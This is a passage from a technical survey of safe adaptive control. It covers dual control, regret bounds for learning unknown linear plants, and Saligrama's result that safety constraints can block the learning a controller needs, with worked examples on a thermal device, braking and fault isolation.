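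The figures also conflict with their definitions. Every early window is a stretch of 1,000 consecutive steps, so the average early rate cannot be higher than the peak, but it is higher in the rows for the penalty alone and the shield alone. Some of the numbers must come from a different calculation or from different runs, so the comparison between the variants is unreliable. Tomashevskiy also doesn't fully analyze driving performance, so the rates might be lower partly because the car merges less readily.

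Comparing the two speeds makes most sense for changes that give some warning, such as wear, nightfall or the approach of rush hour. LILAC+ forecasts from the changes it has seen so far, so it cannot forecast a propeller breaking for the first time. Until that happens, the required speed is close to zero and the ratio gives no reason for caution. When the propeller breaks, the drone can rely only on the margin it was already keeping.

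## When safety prevents the learning it needs

In Feldbaum's dual control, each command is meant both to steer the plant and to reveal how it behaves. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe finding the right mix of these two aims as the grand goal of adaptive control.

A command has a dual effect when it both controls the plant and changes how much uncertainty remains about it. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), a command has no dual effect if the remaining uncertainty does not depend on past commands, and then probing gains nothing. An engineer can then design the estimator and the controller separately. But if the strength of an actuator is unknown, a larger command reveals more about it, and learning about the actuator can conflict with controlling the plant.

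### Caution that stops learning

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show the conflict on a plant with one state variable. A simplified version is $x_{t+1} = x_t + b u_t + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the controller's belief about $b$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. If effort costs nothing, the command that minimises the expected squared deviation at the next step, and the variance that remains after that step, are

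$$u = -\frac{\mu}{\mu^2 + v}\,x , \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \frac{v\,\sigma^2}{u^2 v + \sigma^2} .$$

Suppose $\mu = 1$, $v = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $x = 1$. The cautious command is about $-0.01$, and it lowers the variance only from 100 to 99. A controller that ignored its uncertainty would apply $-1$ and reduce the variance to 0.99, but the expected squared deviation at the next step would be 101 instead of 2. The cautious controller's uncertainty keeps its commands so small that it learns little from them and remains uncertain. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. In an unstable plant it ends by itself, but only because the deviation grows until even a cautious command is large enough for the controller to learn from.

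The cautious command is optimal if the controller looks only one step ahead. With two steps, the first command also affects how well the controller can choose the second. In Klenske and Hennig's numerical example, the expected cost is lowest when the first command is slightly above or slightly below zero, so the best first command deliberately probes the system. Even with two steps, there is no closed formula for that command, and *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) describes the general problem as intractable. Planners that take future measurements into account, such as A-SLS, are practical approximations.

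Good control can also limit learning. Suppose a controller always applies $u_t = -0.5x_t$ to the plant $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$. It can then learn only $a - 0.5b$ from the data, so it cannot distinguish $a = 1$, $b = 1$ from $a = 1.5$, $b = 2$. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) proves more generally that algorithms with low regret settle on commands close to the optimal ones, and so collect too little data about other commands to identify the best policy efficiently.

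### The price of starting from ignorance

The performance a controller loses while learning an unknown plant, called its regret, is best understood for the linear-quadratic regulator with unknown matrices $A$ and $B$. A rough calculation shows how fast regret must grow. If the controller varies its commands randomly with variance $q$, the variation adds about $qT$ to the regret over $T$ steps. The squared error of its estimates falls to about $1/(qT)$, and acting on such estimates for $T$ steps adds about $1/q$. The sum is smallest at $q = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T}$. *Rate-matching the regret lower-bound in the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics* (2022) proves an upper bound on regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as the known lower bound.

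Most such results assume that the controller starts with a policy that already keeps the plant stable. Given such a policy, *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) shows that doubling both the number of state variables and the number of actuators multiplies the leading term of the regret by only about 2.8. The quality of the initial policy affects only terms that matter less and less as $T$ grows. However, *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) reports that properties of the plant other than its size can have an exponential effect on regret in many reasonable classes of systems.

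Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study a controller that starts without a stabilising policy and has a single run, with no resets or simulator. They prove that for every algorithm there is some plant on which the regret is at least exponential in the plant's size, even without noise.

The proof uses the plant $x_{t+1} = A x_t + u_t$, where the entries of $A$ are independent random numbers. A controller that knew $A$ would apply $u = -Ax$ and bring the plant to rest in one step, at a cost of about 41. The learner sees the whole state, but at each step it learns only how $A$ acts on the directions it has already tried. The next state has a large random component in untried directions, which the learner cannot cancel in advance. With high probability, the squared length of that component at least doubles at every step for the first $n/8$ steps, where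 $n$ is the number of state variables. For $n = 160$, the learner's cost reaches at least 520,000 within 20 steps.

Few machines are like this, because an engineer usually knows much of the structure. For example, a joint's speed is known to be the rate at which its angle changes. This knowledge leaves far fewer numbers to learn. After mild damage, the old policy may still stabilise the plant, in which case the exponential start-up penalty does not apply. The theorem matters most for severe damage to an unstable machine with many interacting parts.

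Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm whose start-up regret is close to the lower bound. It identifies the plant with enormous commands, computes a stabilising policy and then lets the state decay. They leave open whether smaller commands could achieve the same regret. These results cover only regret, and commands that large might destroy a real plant.

### Evidence has to come before commitment

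Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, asks what a controller can learn if it must respect the plant's limits throughout. Suppose a machine may be healthy or worn, and the controller does not know which. Saligrama requires uniform safety, which means that the same policy must satisfy

$$\Pr{}_{\theta}(\text{the plant breaks a limit within } T \text{ steps}) \le \delta$$

for every model $\theta$ that is plausible at the start. The policy may use its data and end up treating healthy and worn machines differently, but the guarantee has to hold for both.

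Saligrama measures the regret $R_T(\pi;\theta)$ of a policy $\pi$ against an oracle, an ideal controller that knows the true model and has to be safe only under that model.

On a healthy machine, the oracle can use full power at once, but the learner has to avoid any action that would doom a worn machine. Saligrama defines commitment as the first action after which no safe continuation exists under the alternative model, here the worn one. Until then, the controller can still keep the machine safe if it turns out to be worn.

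The result of the committing action comes too late to justify choosing it, so Saligrama counts only the evidence gathered earlier, the precommitment information $I_{\text{pre}}$. This is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that any uniformly safe policy can produce between the two models' records, each cut off before the result of the committing action. The divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which the data favour the true model over the alternative. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and two nats correspond to a factor of about 7.4.

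On a worn machine, commitment leads to a violation, so the controller may commit there with a probability of at most $\delta$. How much more often it can commit on a healthy machine depends on how different the two records are. The probability that it never commits on a healthy machine is at least $\tfrac12 e^{-I_{\text{pre}}} - \delta$. Let $G_T$ be the reward that is available only after commitment. Then

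$$R_T(\pi;\theta) \ \ge\ G_T\Big(\tfrac12 e^{-I_{\text{pre}}} - \delta\Big) - \zeta_T ,$$

where $\zeta_T$ is a small allowance for runs in which the controller breaks a limit. If $I_{\text{pre}}$ stays bounded however long the machine runs, and $\delta$ and $\zeta_T$ are negligible, every safe controller loses at least a fixed fraction of $G_T$. A better estimator cannot change this, because the bound holds for any use of the data.

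### A machine with limited thermal headroom

Saligrama's main example is a device that can absorb only a limited amount of heat. The controller chooses a command $u_t$ between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of $u_t$. The remaining headroom $d_t$ must never become negative, and it obeys

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \theta u_t^2 , \qquad y_t = \theta u_t + \text{noise} ,$$

where $y_t$ is the sensor reading. A healthy device has $\theta = 0$ and never heats up. Suppose a worn one has $\theta = 1$, the headroom starts at 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and the horizon is 10,000 steps.

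The oracle on a healthy device uses full power throughout and earns 10,000. A controller stays safe on a worn device only if the sum of $u_t^2$ is at most 1. Within that limit, the highest reward is 100, from a constant command of 0.01. The remaining 9,900 is $G_T$, which only a controller that commits can earn.

Each command $u_t$ issued before the controller commits supplies $u_t^2/(2 \times 0.25)$ nats of information. The squared commands must sum to at most 1, so together they supply at most 2 nats. Saligrama sets the permitted risk at $T^{-2}$, here one in 100 million, and committing reliably at that risk takes about $\ln 10^8 = 18.4$ nats.

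Waiting does not help, because gathering evidence uses up headroom. A single command of 1 supplies the full 2 nats immediately and leaves a worn device with no headroom. Ten thousand commands of 0.01 supply 0.0002 nats each, for the same total. Over a million steps, the available evidence would still be 2 nats, while the required evidence would rise to 27.6 because the permitted risk shrinks as the horizon grows.

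With 2 nats, the formula above gives a loss of at least 6.8 per cent of the 9,900, or about 670. Saligrama also proves a sharper version, which gives a loss of at least 87 per cent. For this sensor, one can calculate the best possible test directly. Once a controller has used the whole budget, the combined readings from a healthy and a worn device differ on average by two standard deviations. To keep the risk at one in 100 million, the controller may commit only if the result is at least 5.6 standard deviations from the worn average. A healthy device produces such a result about once in 6,600 runs, so even the best safe controller misses nearly all of the gain.

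This large loss depends on the healthy device having no wear. If its true $\theta$ were 0.25, the oracle could earn only 200 over the 10,000 steps, compared with 100 for a controller that allows for $\theta = 1$. A safe controller would still lose a fixed fraction of this difference, but the loss would be at most 0.01 per step.

The obstruction also occurs outside heating. Saligrama finds it in a linear plant with a quadratic cost, where either of two actuators can counter the disturbance. One of them drains a hidden safety margin, but which one is unknown, and the controller's exact measurements of the regulated state give no information about it. As a result, if the cost puts a small enough weight on effort, the controller's regret grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $\sqrt{T}$.

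### When safe experiments can be repeated

Recovery is possible if the controller has an experiment that is safe under every plausible model, yields information each time and leaves the plant ready for the next experiment. Saligrama proves that a controller can then approach the oracle's performance with regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The proof also requires that the plant be described by a single unknown number that stays constant, and that assuming a lower value always be more cautious. Finally, the loss in reward must be at most proportional to the error in the assumed value.

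Braking satisfies these conditions. In each episode, a car starts at a distance $D$ from a wall, chooses its speed and brakes fully. If its true deceleration is $\theta$, the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2D\theta}$. The learner chooses its speed using the lower end of a confidence interval for $\theta$, then measures the deceleration as the car stops. Full braking is both the safe action and the informative one, and it does not degrade the brakes.

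Saligrama simulated this with $D = 1$, a true $\theta$ of 1, a plausible range from 0.5 to 1.5 and sensor noise of 0.3. A controller that always assumed the worst would drive at 1.00, while the oracle would drive at 1.41. With the risk set for 5,000 episodes, the formula for the confidence interval implies that a typical learner would start to speed up after about 15 episodes and reach 1.27 after 100 and 1.37 after 1,000. None of the 20,000 simulated learners hit the wall.

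A controller that acted on its best estimate, without a margin, would choose too high a speed in half of all episodes, because the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. More measurements would make the overshoot smaller but no less frequent. By the eleventh episode, the chance of at least one violation would be 82 per cent.

Safety limits also leave room for learning in some other constrained problems. Saligrama cites a 2026 paper by Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh in which a linear regulator with safety limits achieves regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, because safe operation keeps supplying information. However, a controller that can safely gather plenty of information may still be unable to recover. It may need different policies to rule out different alternatives, or it may have no safe way to reach the better operating regime after identifying it.

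### Ways around the limit

Simulation can supply a stabilising policy before the controller starts, which removes the exponential start-up loss for plants that resemble the simulated ones. It helps much less with the thermal device, where the only missing information is which device the controller is operating. There, simulation helps only if it rules out one of the models beforehand, and an unforeseen kind of damage could make that exclusion wrong.

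A backup controller also supplies a stabilising policy from the start. It can postpone commitment only if it creates a safe continuation that did not exist before. For the thermal device, the best backup is to switch off the power, and the limit of 2 nats already accounts for that. An emergency cooling system would be different because it would increase the headroom. A human operator could help by stopping the machine and inspecting it, but the benefit would come from new evidence. Even with these measures, the machine is still exposed to damage that disables the backup or develops faster than a person can respond.

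Resets remove the assumption that the plant can never regain the margin it has used up. If the thermal device could cool down completely after each test, ten tests would supply 20 nats, more than the 18.4 needed to commit. Gradual recovery could also be enough. If a worn device regained 0.01 of headroom per step, the controller could collect 18.4 nats in about 820 steps, or 8 per cent of the horizon. At 0.001 per step, it would need about 8,200 steps. But the reset has to restore the margin that the test used up, and returning a robot arm to its starting position does not repair a fatigue crack. Evidence from successive tests also adds up only if the plant stays the same between them, so the controller would never collect 18.4 nats about a device that changes after every fifth test.

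An additional sensor can remove the obstruction without any change to the plant. The original sensor responds only while the device is running. Suppose a second sensor measures the remaining headroom, with the same noise variance of 0.25. The controller uses half of the worn device's headroom and then switches the power off. The headroom is then 0.5 on a worn device and 1 on a healthy one. Each reading adds half a nat of information without using more headroom, so about 37 readings are enough. This assumes that the noise is independent across readings. A slow drift in the sensor could look like wear, and more readings would not average it out.

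A controller with limited sensing may still benefit from narrowing down where a fault lies. In another of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components was faulty, and the controller could inspect one at a time for 36 rounds before it had to act. It then divided its protective effort among the components it had not ruled out, 3.6 of them on average. It never ruled out the faulty component in 100,000 trials. Its average reward was 0.39 per round, compared with 0.16 for a controller that protected all eight and 1 for one that knew the faulty component, so it recovered 28 per cent of the possible gain.

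Accepting a larger risk changes the safety requirement itself. The table applies the best test for the thermal device at four levels of risk.

| Accepted risk of ruining a worn device | Chance that a healthy device gets full power |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.015% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 64% |

The test uses up all the headroom, so a device that fails it has to stand idle afterwards, even if it is healthy. The risk also applies to each decision separately, so a fleet operator who accepted a 5 per cent risk on each of fifty worn devices would expect to ruin two or three. For a single machine, the risk builds up over repeated changes, as in the earlier survival example.

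Saligrama's theorem assumes a limit on the probability of any violation, so it does not apply if the controller instead has a budget for the total amount of violation. According to Saligrama, earlier work on safe linear bandits, a simpler decision problem, showed that such a budget allows the exploration near the boundary that uniform safety rules out, and that near-optimal learning is then possible. But like other soft constraints, the budget cannot protect a machine that its first violation would destroy.
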